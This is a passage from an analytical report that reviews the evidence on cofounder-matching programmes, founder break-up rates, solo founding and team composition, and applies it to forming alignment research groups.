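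| Source | Greylock | Castillo | Antler | City AM, Antler | Li and Bernstein |

Only Entrepreneur First has figures for enough stages to follow a group most of the way through, and they come from different years and cities. Suppose 100 people join. Over the eight weeks, 80 of them find a partner at some point, if the firm's own figure is right. If they behave like the Berlin cohort, they form 98 trial teams, and about 72 of those end without pitching, which leaves about 26 teams, or 52 people, to pitch to the committee. Going by the annual and running totals, 12 to 17 companies then win funding, and they include 25 to 33 of the original 100 people.

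After that stage, the figures cover only companies, not the people in them. In 2021, Sifted, a news site that covers European startups, combined the firm's data with data from Dealroom, a company database. It found that about one in ten of the companies on the firm's website had raised a Series A, usually a startup's first large round of venture capital, or gone further. At that rate, this group would produce one or two such companies. The share has probably grown since, because many of the companies were very young in 2021. But a company can raise a Series A after one of its founders has left, so we can't tell from this share how many pairs stayed together.

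Finding someone to work with is therefore the easier part for Hanna. About a third of those who find a partner at some point end up with a funded company. If a research programme borrowed this model and wanted ten funded pairs, it might need to admit 60 to 80 people, all free to leave their jobs. Finding that many could be difficult, because far fewer people have the background to lead alignment research than might start a software company.

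### How much the figures can show

A success rate can look very different depending on whether it is a share of applicants, residents or funded companies. *Here comes the next gen of Australian startups* (Guedes, 2026) reports that less than 1% of Antler's applicants secure investment. About 2,000 people had applied for the residency and 57 had got in. One per cent of 2,000 is 20 people, or about a third of the residents, so a funding rate just under 1% of applicants could mean fairly good odds for someone who has been admitted. Antler also reports that 80% of its British companies raise another early round within nine months. This figure isn't comparable with the 80% at Entrepreneurs First, because it covers only companies that Antler had already chosen to fund.

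Even simple totals are hard to compare. Sifted reported in 2021 that Entrepreneur First had created over 500 startups, and in 2025 that it had paired around 500 founding teams. Before the 2021 report, the firm had already been investing in at least 100 startups a year, so the two totals are unlikely to count the same thing. Neither can include every trial pair, since one Berlin cohort alone formed 49.

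Selective entry is a bigger problem, because it could explain the good results even if matching had no effect. In Clearer Thinking's *How can you tell if you're cut out for entrepreneurship?* (2023), Clifford said that ordinary employment is a much better path than entrepreneurship for the median person, and that he would be very surprised if most of the people his firm funds were not in the top few per cent for IQ. He also cited two studies which found that people who graduated in recessions, when banks were hiring less, were more likely to found companies, and that those companies did better on average than companies founded in normal years. If that is right, unusually able people do well as founders even when nobody matches them.

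Antler's chief executive, Magnus Grimeland, gave a similar reason for working with residents before investing. He told McKinsey (2023) that spending a lot of time with people reduces the risk of the investment because Antler gets to know them. This may be a very good way to choose whom to fund, and a funder of alignment research could use it too, but it is a way to select people rather than match them with cofounders.

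Nobody has compared the teams with a suitable group of other founders. Bentinck told Greylock that almost a decade of data showed that her firm's teams were more likely to survive than teams that formed on their own, but she gave no figures and did not say which teams she was comparing them with. The firm's funded teams have also passed several rounds of selection that most other teams have not, so they would look better even if their cofounders were no better matched. Li argues for having a cofounder on the grounds that only four of Y Combinator's top 100 companies joined without one, but this means little unless we know how many of its other companies did.

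Entrepreneurs First's expansion to other cities allows a rough comparison of how its method performs in different places. In Sifted's *Entrepreneurs First CEO Alice Bentinck* (2025), Bentinck said that the expansion brought decent returns but that "our returns in London were way better". London may have had stronger applicants, more investors or more experienced staff, and returns are a weak measure of how well people were paired. Still, the method alone doesn't determine the results, so copying it for a new group, such as alignment researchers, may not reproduce London's results.

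The operators also have reasons to publish good news, since they need applicants and the two investment firms need money from investors. Entrepreneurs First valued its portfolio at over $16 billion when it raised $200 million in 2026, but *Entrepreneurs First crowned a unicorn following $200m fundraise* (Lewin, 2026) reported that the firm had not yet sold any of its positions. A few very successful companies can account for most of such a valuation. Clifford told Clare News that the way to judge the firm is by the most important companies it produces. That makes sense for an investor, and it may explain why nobody publishes what became of the ordinary pair. A charity trying to produce research leads would care much more about the ordinary pair, because it could not count on one enormous success to pay for the rest.

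The committees also do not judge research leadership. James McClure, a partner at Antler, told Guedes that most of the firm's founders need early revenue or letters of intent from customers. For more experimental technology, he looks for a proof of concept and scientific validation. This is closer to what a research funder would want, but eight weeks is little time to meet that standard. None of the three operators reports testing participants' skills before and after, so their figures cannot show whether anyone became more capable.

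Nobody appears to have published a proper independent evaluation of matching at any of the three. Sifted's 2021 analysis comes closest, but it relied partly on the firm's own data and had no comparison group. The operators already have much of what a proper evaluation would need. Antler interviewed more than 800 people for its July 2026 residency in Sydney and turned down over 700. If it tracked both the applicants who narrowly missed a place and those who narrowly got one, it could learn how many would have found a partner and started a company without the residency.

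## Company records on founder departures and team size

American startups use Carta's software to record who owns their shares. Unlike the three operators, Carta publishes how often founders leave funded startups. Its figures do not separate founders who met through a matching programme from old friends or colleagues, but programmes can use them as a baseline. If funded pairs from a cohort parted less often than Carta's pairs, that would be some evidence that trial splits remove bad matches early.

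### How often a founder leaves

Peter Walker, Carta's head of insights, publishes these figures in short posts. The most recent, *Cofounder Breakup Rates May Be Slightly Declining* (Walker, 2026), covers 18,920 American startups that began with two founders between 2016 and 2025 and raised outside investment. Of those founded in 2017, 25.6% had lost a founder by year four.

Three earlier posts give different figures for the 2017 cohort. *Will your cofounder leave?* (Walker, 2024) put founder losses by year four at 24.1%, and *Cofounder Breakups Are Becoming Slightly More Common* (Walker, 2025) put them at 20.3%. *Cofounder Departure Rates by Year After Founding* (Walker, 2025) reported 17.1% after three years.

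| Post | Sample | What the percentage counts | 2017 startups |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 13,133 founders in teams of two | Unclear | 24.1% by year four |
| April 2025 | 76,978 founders in teams of two or three | Companies, according to the text | 20.3% by year four |
| October 2025 | 22,352 founders in teams of two or three | Founders | 17.1% after three years (first quarter of 2017 only) |
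| March 2026 | 18,920 companies with two founders | Companies | 25.6% by year four |

Much of the difference arises because one post counts companies and another counts founders. When one of two founders leaves, the company has lost a founder, but only half its founders have left. If 25.6% of two-founder companies lose someone, and each founder leaves independently with probability p, then (1 − p)² = 74.4% and p is about 14%, or one founder in seven. Walker writes that about a quarter of founders leave before they have earned all their shares, which typically takes four years, but a quarter is closer to the proportion of companies that lose one.

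Partners probably do not leave independently, since both may go when a company gets into trouble, or one may follow the other out. If partners always left together, 25.6% of founders would leave, and if one always stayed behind, 12.8% would. The October figure, 17.1% after only three years, is already above the 14% expected if partners left independently, so both partners may leave quite often. But that sample also includes teams of three, and it is limited to companies that had raised venture capital.

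The April figure is harder to reconcile with the others. It includes teams of three, which should raise the share of companies that lose someone, because more people could leave. At 14% each, 36% of three-founder companies would lose at least one. Yet the figure is lower than the one for pairs alone. Walker probably described a share of founders as a share of companies, since 20.3% after four years would be consistent with 17.1% after three. The December post refers to startups in its headline and founders in its text, but its 24.1% is close enough to 25.6% that it is probably a share of companies. If so, about a quarter of funded pairs lose a founder within four years, and between one in seven and one in five founders leave.

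Founding pairs continue to break up after year four. Carta's *Dynamic duos* (2026) reports that more than 40% of the two-founder teams formed between 2016 and 2018 broke up within eight years. If the 2017 startups are typical of that group, at least 19% of the pairs still together at year four parted in the next four years, compared with about 26% of all pairs in the first four. Jovanovic's theory of job matching predicts that the risk falls over time because bad matches end early, and it does fall, but not by much. Even four years of working together therefore leaves a lot of uncertainty about whether a pair will last, and a few weeks of trial projects can hardly resolve more of it.

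Founder departures rose for several years and now seem to be falling slightly. In October 2025, Walker reported that nearly one in four founders of startups from late 2021 had left within three years, compared with 17.1% for startups from early 2017. In the March 2026 data, departures peaked among startups founded between 2020 and 2022 and were slightly lower among newer ones. The two posts are compatible because the October sample included only companies incorporated by mid-2023. Walker thinks the peak probably had many causes, including the surge in startup funding in those years and its sudden end. Carta has tracked the newest companies for only a year or two, so their departure rates could still rise to the earlier peak.

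These figures leave out some break-ups. Walker points out that a rift between founders sometimes causes a company to shut down, and his December 2024 sample excluded startups that had shut down. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies close and 20 of the remaining 80 lose a founder, giving a recorded rate of 25%. If founders had also parted at ten of the closed companies, the true rate would be 30%, but if they had parted at only two, it would be 22%. The recorded rate is therefore too low only if founders parted more often at closed companies than at surviving ones. That seems likely, but Carta has not published the figures needed to check this.

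A single programme would need years of data to show convincingly that its founders stay together more often than this baseline. If 30 funded pairs lost founders at the same rate as Carta's, about eight would lose one by year four, but chance alone could easily produce anything from three to twelve. Research groups may also have a different baseline, because a startup founder who leaves early gives up shares, and a non-profit founder has none to give up. When a research lead leaves one group to start another, the first group loses a leader, but the number of leads in the field stays the same.

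### Where the 65% figure comes from

Founders often hear that conflict between cofounders causes 65% of startup failures. eChai's *Harvard Business School Professor Says 65% of Startups Fail for One Reason* attributes the figure to Noam Wasserman's research on more than 10,000 founders. If the figure were correct, choosing a cofounder well would prevent more failures than fixing every other problem combined.

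Older versions of the claim are less specific. Navarro (2015), writing in *Fortune*, also cited Wasserman but blamed problems within management teams. Wasserman (2012), in *Reasons for Failure in High-Potential Startups*, blamed "people problems", which included founders' tensions with the people they hired as well as with each other. He took the 65% figure from an article by a Harvard colleague, Bill Sahlman, from about 25 years earlier, and said the number had set the direction of his own research.

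For *What Do Venture Capitalists Do?* (1989), Gorman and Sahlman sent a questionnaire to about 100 venture capitalists in December 1984, and 49 replied. They asked each investor to think of up to three companies that had fallen so far short of their goals that they might not survive as independent companies, and to rank the causes. The investors described 96 companies and ranked ineffective senior management first for 62 of them (65%).

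Conflict between founders was not one of the options. The 65% would include a company whose founders got on well but ran it badly, or one with a poor chief executive whom the investors had hired. The companies were in serious trouble but had not necessarily failed. Most had several problems. The investors blamed senior management alone in only seven of the 96, and they cited late or unsuccessful product development in about half.

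Gorman and Sahlman doubted that the answers could be taken at face value. A lead investor typically visited a company every three weeks, stayed for half a day and dealt mainly with its senior managers, so almost any failure could look like the managers' fault. The investors had also removed an average of three chief executives each during their careers, which they would have found hard to justify if management was not the problem. The survey did not cover how often successful companies had weak managers, so it can't show how much weak management raises the risk of failure.

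*How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions*, a survey of 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms, found that they attribute both success and failure more to the team than to the business. They may be right, but they also use this belief to decide whom to fund, which makes it very difficult to compare solo founders with teams.

### Solo founders, teams and investors' preferences

Solo founders and pairs each started 36% of the new companies on Carta in 2025. Pairs also closed 36% of that year's funding rounds, but solo founders closed only 20%. Teams of three or more started the remaining 28% of companies and closed the remaining 44% of rounds. These larger teams therefore seem to be the most successful at raising money, although Carta concludes that two-founder teams are.

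These percentages cover different groups of companies, though. The companies that raised rounds were of all ages, and solo founders were less common when the older ones began. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2025* (2025) avoids this problem by following startups from a single year. Solo founders led 35% of the companies incorporated in 2024 but only 17% of those that also closed a venture capital round that year, so they were about 38% as likely as teams to raise a round that quickly.

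Raising money is a poor test of whether teams work better than solo founders, because investors prefer teams. *Solo vs. Co* (Howell and Bingham, 2019) notes that most venture capitalists are reluctant to fund solo founders. Suppose solo founders and pairs run equally good companies, but investors fund 10% of the solo founders and 20% of the pairs. If funded companies grow faster, the pairs will also grow faster on average, and investors will take this as proof that they were right to prefer teams.

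Looking only at funded companies creates the opposite bias. If investors demand more from solo founders, those who get funded will be better on average than the funded pairs. Walker, in *Confirmed You Must Have a Cofounder to Succeed Right*, reports that solo founders run 15% of the companies on Carta that have reached a Series D, usually the fourth large round of venture capital. This shows that solo founders can reach late funding rounds, but not that a typical solo founder would.

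Founders know that investors prefer teams, so someone who could easily attract a cofounder has good reason to find one before asking for money. Solo founders also include people who never wanted outside investment.

According to Li, four of the companies in Y Combinator's top 100 joined without a cofounder. How their success rate compares with that of teams depends on what share of all Y Combinator companies had solo founders. If the share was 4%, solo founders were as likely as teams to reach the top 100. If it was 20%, they were only about a sixth as likely.

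Studying companies that raised money from customers reduces the influence of investors. Greenberg and Mollick (2020), in *Sole Survivors*, surveyed people who had raised money between 2009 and May 2015 on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for products and creative projects. They kept only those who had set up a formal organisation, which left 3,526 ventures. Solo founders had started 28% of them, pairs 31% and larger teams 41%. Solo founders had raised more than pairs and no less than larger teams, so these backers, unlike venture capitalists, did not seem to mind the lack of a cofounder.

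The table gives the shares implied by the paper's simplest models, which do not adjust for differences between the groups. The columns add up to slightly less than 100% because they leave out mergers and acquisitions.

| At the time of the survey | Solo founder | Two founders | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running as a business | 66% | 47% | 46% |
| Running as a non-profit or artistic project | 24% | 33% | 36% |
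| No longer operating | 8% | 18% | 17% |

The gap remained when Greenberg and Mollick adjusted for industry, money raised, the founders' aims and experience, and how many worked full time. The odds that a solo founder's venture had stopped operating were about 54% lower than for a team of three or more. Solo founders also reported about the same revenue as larger teams and slightly more than pairs, by less than a fifth of a step on a 12-step scale from nothing to over $10 million.

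Survival rates may overstate how well solo founders do. One person can keep a small business going on very little money, while two people who need salaries may sensibly close it and do something better. Greenberg and Mollick found that their result did not come from businesses that earned nothing, but a business can earn something and still not be worth two people's time. About 45% of the ventures were in the arts, and only 16% of those surveyed answered any of the questionnaire. Everyone in the sample had already run a successful campaign, which takes some ability to make something and sell it. The solo founders may therefore have had the balanced skills described in Lazear's theory.

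Greenberg and Mollick call their work descriptive, because people choose whether to found alone, so it does not show that Hanna should have turned Marta down. It still weakens the general claim that any cofounder is better than none, which they describe as the premise of matching websites. Their work is less informative about research groups, which rarely have customers and depend on a few funders, much as startups depend on investors. If those funders prefer teams, a researcher may need a cofounder to get a grant even if she could do the research alone.

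### AI tools and the rise of solo founding

Walker and Shad (2025), in *Solo Founders Report 2025*, found that the share of new companies on Carta started by solo founders rose from 23.7% in 2019 to 36.3% in the first half of 2025. Carta's reports differ on how sudden the recent rise was. Its *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026) shows the share rising from 31% in 2024 to 36% in 2025, but the previous year's edition put the 2024 share at 35%.

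The share is higher still at Stripe Atlas, an online service for setting up an American company. Carey (2026), in *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, reports that solo founders accounted for 63% of the corporations formed there in the second quarter of 2026, up to the time of writing. Atlas and Carta probably attract different founders, since someone with no partners or investors has little need for Carta's software, which tracks who owns a company.

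Walker and Shad suggest that AI lets one person both build and sell. In the earlier two-skill model, Hanna's half of what she makes with Marta is 0.405. If an AI tool raised her selling score from 0.3 to 0.45, she would make as much alone, and with any higher score she would make more. A good enough tool would therefore weaken the case for matching people with different skills. It would be less help to a founder who needs someone to argue with or to judge the tool's work.

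AI cannot explain the whole trend. Carta reports that the solo share doubled over ten years, which would put it at about 18% in the mid-2010s. It had already risen to 24% by 2019, before AI could write much useful software. The share has grown faster since then, which is consistent with AI tools helping, but Walker and Shad also mention well-known solo successes and founders' wish to keep creative control.

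As more people have founded companies alone, their revenues have become more unequal. Among solo-founded companies on Atlas, median revenue in the first six months was 23% lower in 2025 than a year earlier, while revenue at the top tenth rose by 19%. The top tenth made 61 times as much as the median in 2025, up from 34 times four years earlier. If AI makes it easier to start a company, many of the extra founders may be people who would not have managed it before, and they would lower the median even if AI helped everyone.

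Carey also found that solo-founded companies earned more at first, but by month 24 the top tenth of companies with several founders earned 53% more than the top tenth with one. Adjusting for outside funding did not remove the gap. Split between two founders, however, that revenue is about 23% less per person than a solo founder's. Among companies without investors, the top 1% of teams earned only 5% more than the top 1% of solo founders. The finding that teams pull ahead does not obviously serve Stripe's interest in encouraging solo founders, to whom it sells Atlas.

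The most successful solo founders were about twice as likely as ordinary ones to sell products that depend on AI. This is evidence of what customers wanted to buy, but not of whether AI had replaced a cofounder. A trial registered by Kim, Kim and Koning (2025), *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, comes closer to testing whether AI can do that. They enrolled 585 ventures in an eight-week online programme and randomly chose about half to receive extra training in using AI throughout the business. They plan to measure progress and survival six months later. The trial does not randomise the number of founders, but the researchers record team size at the start, so they could check whether the training helped solo founders more.

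### What losing a founder costs

Founders often leave companies that are already failing, so comparing companies that lose a founder with companies that do not would exaggerate the harm done by the loss. Studying deaths largely avoids this problem. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) used American census and tax records to find roughly 25,000 young firms where a member of the initial team had died aged 60 or under. They compared each with a firm that had no such death, matched by age, legal form, industry and state, and with a team of similar size and average age. The two groups had been growing at the same rate before the deaths, which supports the assumption that the deaths were close to random.

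A founder's death seems to raise a firm's chance of closing within a year from less than one in ten to about one in three. The reported increases are about 26% for the death of a founder and 2% for the death of another first-year employee, and these are almost certainly percentage points. An earlier version of the study, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2021), *Founding Teams and Startup Performance*, pooled founders with early employees and found an increase of 12 percentage points over a baseline of about 7.5%. If a founder's death raised that baseline by only 26% of its value, it would add about two points, and the pooled average could not be 12.

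The gap was still 24 points after five years, so nearly all the extra closures happened immediately. Firms that survived employed 6.9% fewer people over the following years than they otherwise would have. In the 2021 version, the reduction in firm size lasted at least ten years, was greater for small teams, and was about the same in high-technology industries as elsewhere. Choi and colleagues later replaced the formula behind those estimates because the results could depend on the units of measurement, so the direction of the estimates is more reliable than their size.

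This study defines "founder" broadly. In a corporation, the term covers anyone who was there from the first quarter and was among the three highest earners in the first year, so it includes some senior employees. This probably makes the loss of a true founder look less harmful than it is. But the sample also includes businesses with a single owner, such as a plumber's firm, which may close when the owner dies regardless of its prospects. Including them would exaggerate the harm to a company with a surviving cofounder.

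Founder departures would explain only a small part of startup failure even if each did as much damage as a founder's death. On that assumption, departures among Carta's 2017 pairs would have closed six or seven companies in every hundred. This estimate excludes disputes that destroy a company before anyone leaves. An ordinary departure may do less harm than a death, because the founder can hand over their work and may no longer have been contributing much. It may also do more harm if it follows months of fighting over control.

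Employees may leave after a founder does. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper that also uses founders' deaths, found that losing a founder increased staff turnover, especially in older and larger startups and among employees who had worked with the founder longer. A research group could lose staff in the same way, since junior researchers often join to work with a particular person.

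Pairing people with different skills increases this risk. If each founder has a 14% chance of leaving within four years, a group that needs both has a 26% chance of losing at least one in that time. A group is better protected if each founder can do some of the other's work, because the one who stays can keep it going while it looks for a replacement. The two-skill model leaves out this benefit of overlapping skills because it assumes that both partners stay.

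## Skill mix and prior acquaintance in existing teams

Founders who pick their own partners rarely seem to look for skills different from their own. Most start a business with a spouse or relative, or choose someone much like themselves. Researchers have compared many such teams to see which kinds do best. But because the founders chose each other, a difference in results may come from who they were rather than from how well they worked as a combination.

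### How founders choose each other

Ruef, Aldrich and Carter (2003), in *The Structure of Founding Teams*, studied 816 attempts to start a business in the United States. Survey researchers found these attempts by telephoning 64,622 people between 1998 and 2000. The sample includes attempts that later failed, whereas most research on founding teams covers only companies that made some progress.

Nearly half of the attempts had only one founder. Of the 421 teams, 74% were pairs, and 53% included a married or cohabiting couple. Only 15% included business associates. Ruef and colleagues compared the mix of people in these teams with what they would expect if founders teamed up at random. Apart from couples, all-male and all-female teams were five times as common as mixed teams, relative to chance. Teams from a single ethnic group were 27 times as common, even after allowing for family ties. Sociologists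 call this tendency to choose similar partners homophily. Kovács and Sels found in *Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams* that founders of 1,125 American startups also tended to share political views, even after adjusting for their age, gender, location and industry.

Ruef and colleagues found no sign that founders sought partners from different occupations, as a chef might look for a restaurant manager, although they had expected to. About 68% of teams included more than one of four broad occupational groups, but two founders picked at random from the sample would have differed about 74% of the time. Larger teams were less varied than chance would predict. An engineer and a lawyer both count as professionals in this grouping, so some teams may have combined skills in ways the survey missed.

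In Y Combinator's directory, by contrast, technical people matched with non-technical ones more often than chance would predict. People may look for skills different from their own more readily when a website lists everyone's skills and no candidate is a spouse or an old friend. But the directory's users might still have picked somebody similar when founding a company.

In the American survey, only 10% of the relationships within teams were between people with no prior tie, meaning they were strangers before the team formed. Teams that included strangers covered 2.1 occupations on average, compared with 1.3 for teams that did not. Ruef and colleagues concluded that avoiding strangers makes teams less varied.

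This comparison probably exaggerates what strangers add. If 68% of teams had at least two occupations, the average for all teams must be at least 1.68, so the figure of 1.3 almost certainly includes solo founders, who have one occupation each. Some teams with strangers must also have had three or more members, because a pair cannot cover more than two occupations. Bigger teams have more room for variety whether or not their members already know each other. Former business acquaintances also did not form clearly less varied teams than other people, although Ruef and colleagues had expected them to.

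### Whether varied teams do better

Jin, Madison and colleagues (2017), in *Entrepreneurial Team Composition Characteristics and New Venture Performance*, combined 55 samples with 8,892 observations in total. They found that new ventures performed better when their teams had more experience and skill overall, more members, and more variety among members. The link was strongest for experience and skill and weakest for variety.

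For someone like Hanna, this suggests giving a partner's ability priority over how much they differ from her. But the measure of variety included differences in age and gender as well as work experience, so it may understate the value of combining skills. Jin and colleagues also warn that many of the original studies covered only businesses that had survived, and that most measured the team and its performance at the same time. A business that is doing well can attract experienced people, so experience and performance would be linked even if those people contributed little.

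Levie and Vanino (2018), in *Team size, diversity and performance of new ventures and SMEs*, pooled 266 estimates from 47 studies of new and small firms, separating the kinds of variety within teams. They classed an effect of about 0.1 as small, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large. To interpret these numbers as correlations, suppose that half of all teams are varied and half do well. A correlation of 0.1 would mean that 55% of the varied teams do well, compared with 45% of the others, and a correlation of 0.3 would mean 65% compared with 35%.

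Functional diversity, meaning a mix of work backgrounds such as sales and engineering, had roughly medium-sized associations with both sales and profit. These were the only significant associations that were consistent across studies. They support the two-skill model, at least for firms that have something to sell.

The results for innovation, which is closer to what a research group does, are much less stable. Functional diversity had a very small negative link with innovation across all firms, but Levie and Vanino also report a medium positive link in new ventures and in established small firms. Only seven of the 47 studies measured innovation, so the results may depend heavily on which few studies go into each group.

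The type of work seems to matter too. *Entrepreneurial team diversity and start-up growth in consulting and hospitality* compares Portuguese firms run by two founders. The founders of fast-growing firms had very similar backgrounds in hospitality but more varied ones in knowledge-based consulting. The suggested reason is that consulting is less predictable. If so, research groups should also benefit from variety, since research is even less predictable.

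*Entrepreneurial Teams*, which covers a full cohort of American startups, has a similar result. It measures how varied the first employees' previous industries were. A startup one standard deviation above average on this measure, which would put it ahead of roughly five in six others, had 16% higher employment growth and 10% higher sales growth over five years. Most of the difference came from startups in innovative industries and those whose members could coordinate easily.

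Better startups may find it easier to recruit from several industries, so the analysis also uses cases where a team suddenly lost someone whose skills nobody else had. This is a stronger test than comparing varied teams with uniform ones, but it measures the effect of losing a skill rather than of never having had it. A company organised around one person's skill will suffer when that person leaves, even if it could have done equally well with a plan that never needed the skill.

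Evidence from teams in general, not just startups, is less encouraging. The meta-analysis *Diversity and Team Performance* cautions against promising widespread performance gains from diversity. A programme has a better case for pairing an engineer with a salesperson because the company needs both than for assuming that any difference between partners will help.

### Founders' personalities

Investors sometimes say that a startup needs a hacker to build the product, a hustler to sell it and a hipster to design it. McCarthy, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *The Science of Startups*, tested a version of this idea on a worldwide sample of 26,781 startups. They identified founders through Crunchbase, an online directory of companies, and used software to estimate each founder's personality from Twitter, scoring 30 traits such as modesty and adventurousness. They counted a startup as successful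 if it had listed its shares on a stock exchange, been bought, or bought another company.

The founders fell into six groups with similar scores, which McCarthy and colleagues named Fighters, Operators, Accomplishers, Leaders, Engineers and Developers. Three combinations of three founders were more than twice as likely to succeed as other combinations:

- a Leader and two Developers
- an Operator and two Developers
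- an Engineer, a Leader and a Developer

McCarthy and colleagues take the last of these as support for the hipster, hustler and hacker theory. They class Engineers as hipsters, Leaders as hustlers and Developers as hackers. But these names describe personalities, so a "Developer" is someone whose scores resemble those of people who develop applications, and may never have written software. Developers are the group with no trait at either extreme. Two of the three successful trios contain two founders of the same type, and one consists entirely of hackers, so the results do not clearly favour teams of opposites.

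Some combinations would also look good by chance. Six types can form 56 trios, and McCarthy and colleagues considered 323 variables in all. If none of those variables mattered and each had a 5% chance of appearing significant, about 16 would do so anyway. A programme should therefore see the same trios succeed in a new sample before it recruits by personality.

The sample has other problems, several of which McCarthy and colleagues point out. Crunchbase tends to miss companies that fail early, and probably covers companies with several founders better than those with one. All the founders studied used Twitter. Success may also change how people write, so a founder who has just sold a company might seem more confident than she did when she started it. A company can also count as successful after a sale that earned its founders very little.

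### Similarity among business students

A business school class, like a matching cohort, brings together people who might never have met and asks them to form teams. Gompers, Huang and Wang (2017), in *Homophily in Entrepreneurial Team Formation*, studied MBA students who had to do this. Sharing an ethnicity and gender made two students 25% more likely to join the same team. Similar education raised the chance by 17%, and similar work experience by 11%.

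NBER's *Exploring the Chemistry of Entrepreneurial Teams*, which summarises later work on the same subject, describes the course at Harvard Business School. All first-year students took it, in sections of about 90. Teams of five to seven designed and launched very small businesses, and the best went before a panel of judges at the end of the semester. If a student picks five teammates at random from the other 89 people in her section, each has a 5.6% chance of being chosen. A 25% increase raises that to 7%, so students favoured people like themselves, but most of their choices must have depended on something else.

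Similar students may do well together for reasons other than their similarity, such as already being friends. The sections partly solve this problem because a student can only choose from the people available. Someone whose section happens to include many people of her own background is more likely to team up with one, whatever her ability or taste in partners. Differences between sections can therefore help separate the effect of similarity from the effect of choosing well.

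In their causal analysis, Gompers and colleagues found that shared ethnicity lifted teams from the bottom of the performance range to about the middle, but did not make them more likely to reach the top. Similar partners may communicate more easily, which could prevent the worst failures without producing outstanding work. This matters more to a funder who mainly wants to avoid failed teams than to one who hopes for a few exceptional ones.

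Whether teammates chose each other seems to matter, as well as how similar they are. *Diversity and Performance in Entrepreneurial Teams* (Calder-Wang, Gompers and Huang, 2024) found that ethnically mixed teams did worse when the course assigned teammates at random, but that the disadvantage was smaller when students had chosen each other. People who team up despite an obvious difference may have noticed something promising that the researchers could not measure.

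### The claim that strangers build more valuable companies

Outcast Ventures' *The Founder DNA Study* makes the boldest claim in favour of strangers. The firm looked at 400 American technology companies that had gone public or been sold over 20 years, and sorted their founders into "roommates" (long-term friends), "co-workers" and "strangers" (people who met in order to start a company). The strangers' companies were worth 2.4 times as much as the roommates' when they went public or were sold, and 1.8 times as much as the co-workers'. Outcast Ventures argues that friends avoid difficult conversations and tolerate mediocre work. The firm also runs Catalyst, a programme that introduces founders to each other, and promotes it in the same essay.

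The sample contains only very successful companies, so it can't show how often each kind of team succeeds. In the invented example below, 1,000 pairs of friends and 1,000 pairs of strangers start companies, and any company that doesn't reach a large sale or listing ends up worthless.

| | Friends | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies started | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Worth nothing | 970 | 995 |
| Worth $1 billion | 20 | 2 |
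| Worth $2.4 billion | 10 | 3 |
| Median value of the successes | $1 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Average value of all companies started | $44 million | $9.2 million |

Friends built more companies of both sizes than strangers did, and a founder who chose a friend could expect to do almost five times as well. Among the successes alone, the strangers' median company was worth 2.4 times as much, but only because so few of their companies reached $1 billion and grew no further. This could happen if friends kept going through difficult years and rescued companies that strangers would have abandoned.

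The true ranking could also favour strangers. If only 100 pairs of strangers had started companies and produced the same five successes, their average would be $92 million, about twice that of the friends. Because the successes are the same in both cases, Outcast Ventures would need to know how many companies each kind of team started to tell which case is true.

Chen and Lin (2026) found much smaller differences in a more detailed essay from the same firm, *The Billion-Dollar Founder Study*. They reconstructed the founding histories of 344 companies that had gone public or sold for at least $1 billion. The median value was $2.3 billion for companies whose founders had worked together before and $2.9 billion for the others, a gap of 26%. For companies whose founders had gone to school together, it was $2.5 billion, compared with $2.7 billion for the rest. They conclude that a shared history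 is less of an advantage than people assume, but say that this does not make it a liability.

The two essays do not necessarily conflict, because founders who had never worked together include old friends as well as strangers. If co-workers' companies had a median of $2.3 billion, the ratios in the first essay imply medians of about $4.1 billion for strangers' companies and about $1.7 billion for roommates' companies. A group containing both could have a median of $2.9 billion. But Outcast Ventures does not publish how many companies are in each group. If only a handful had founders who began as strangers, one or two more could change that group's median considerably.

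Broe drew the opposite advice from the same kind of sample. *How 40 Leading Startups Found Their Cofounders* looks at where well-known founders met and concludes that nothing beats finding a cofounder at work or university. But most founders may meet there simply because that is where people spend their time. To know whether these are good places to look, Broe would also need data on unsuccessful startups whose founders met there.

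A sample of successful companies can leave out many family teams. Relatives or married couples founded only 3% of the billion-dollar companies in Chen and Lin's sample, while couples alone were part of more than half the teams that Ruef and colleagues studied. Couples may rarely succeed in building companies this large, or they may rarely try, since many people who open a shop together don't want it to grow that big.

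### What this means for matching strangers

Even a complete record of successes and failures would not show what happens when a programme introduces strangers, because people who already know each other differ from strangers in many ways besides familiarity. A founder who teams up with a former colleague may have picked the best of dozens of people they watched work over several years. Former colleagues also tend to know the same industry and live in the same city.

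Strangers who found companies together may be unusually ambitious, or they may have been turned down by everyone they knew. They may also be more experienced. Among the companies in Chen and Lin's sample that went public, the median value was $5 billion for those with a founder who had previously built and sold a company or taken one public, and $2.6 billion for the rest. If such founders find it easier to attract talented strangers, teams of strangers will appear more successful even if meeting as strangers didn't help them.

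So these studies give Hanna no good reason to turn down a capable friend in favour of a stranger. They suggest that an introduction is most likely to help if she knows mostly other computer vision researchers, because a programme can introduce her to people who do work that she and her friends do badly, or if she has few similar founders around her. Ruef and colleagues found that women were about 1.2 times as likely to be founding alone as chance would predict, and thought this was probably because there were fewer other women to team up with.

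For research groups, the case for partnering with a stranger depends more on what the work needs. A researcher who lacks someone to recruit staff and deal with funders is in much the same position as Hanna. One who wants help choosing a research direction may need a partner with similar training who can spot flaws in the argument. Sales, profits and company valuations are weak evidence of which of these partners would make a research group better.

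Programmes that admit both individuals and existing pairs could make a fairer comparison than any of these studies. Antler's July 2026 residency in Sydney, for example, admitted many of both through the same selection process, and the same staff worked with all of them. Antler could follow everyone it admitted, including those who never found a partner, and compare how many in each group still had a working partnership after several years. The two groups would still differ, but by less than college roommates who build a billion-dollar company differ from strangers who do.

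## Experiments that assign people to teams

A few universities have let researchers randomly assign students to teams in business courses, which avoids the selection effects that make existing companies hard to compare. But the courses are compulsory, and none of the students quit a job to take part.

### Choosing teammates and choosing ideas

The experiment most relevant to matching took place at Hamburg University of Technology, where every undergraduate takes a course in business and entrepreneurship. In *Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams*, Boss, Dahlander and colleagues (2023) randomly divided 939 students into four groups. The first group chose both their teammates and their business idea, the second only their teammates, the third only their idea, and the fourth neither.

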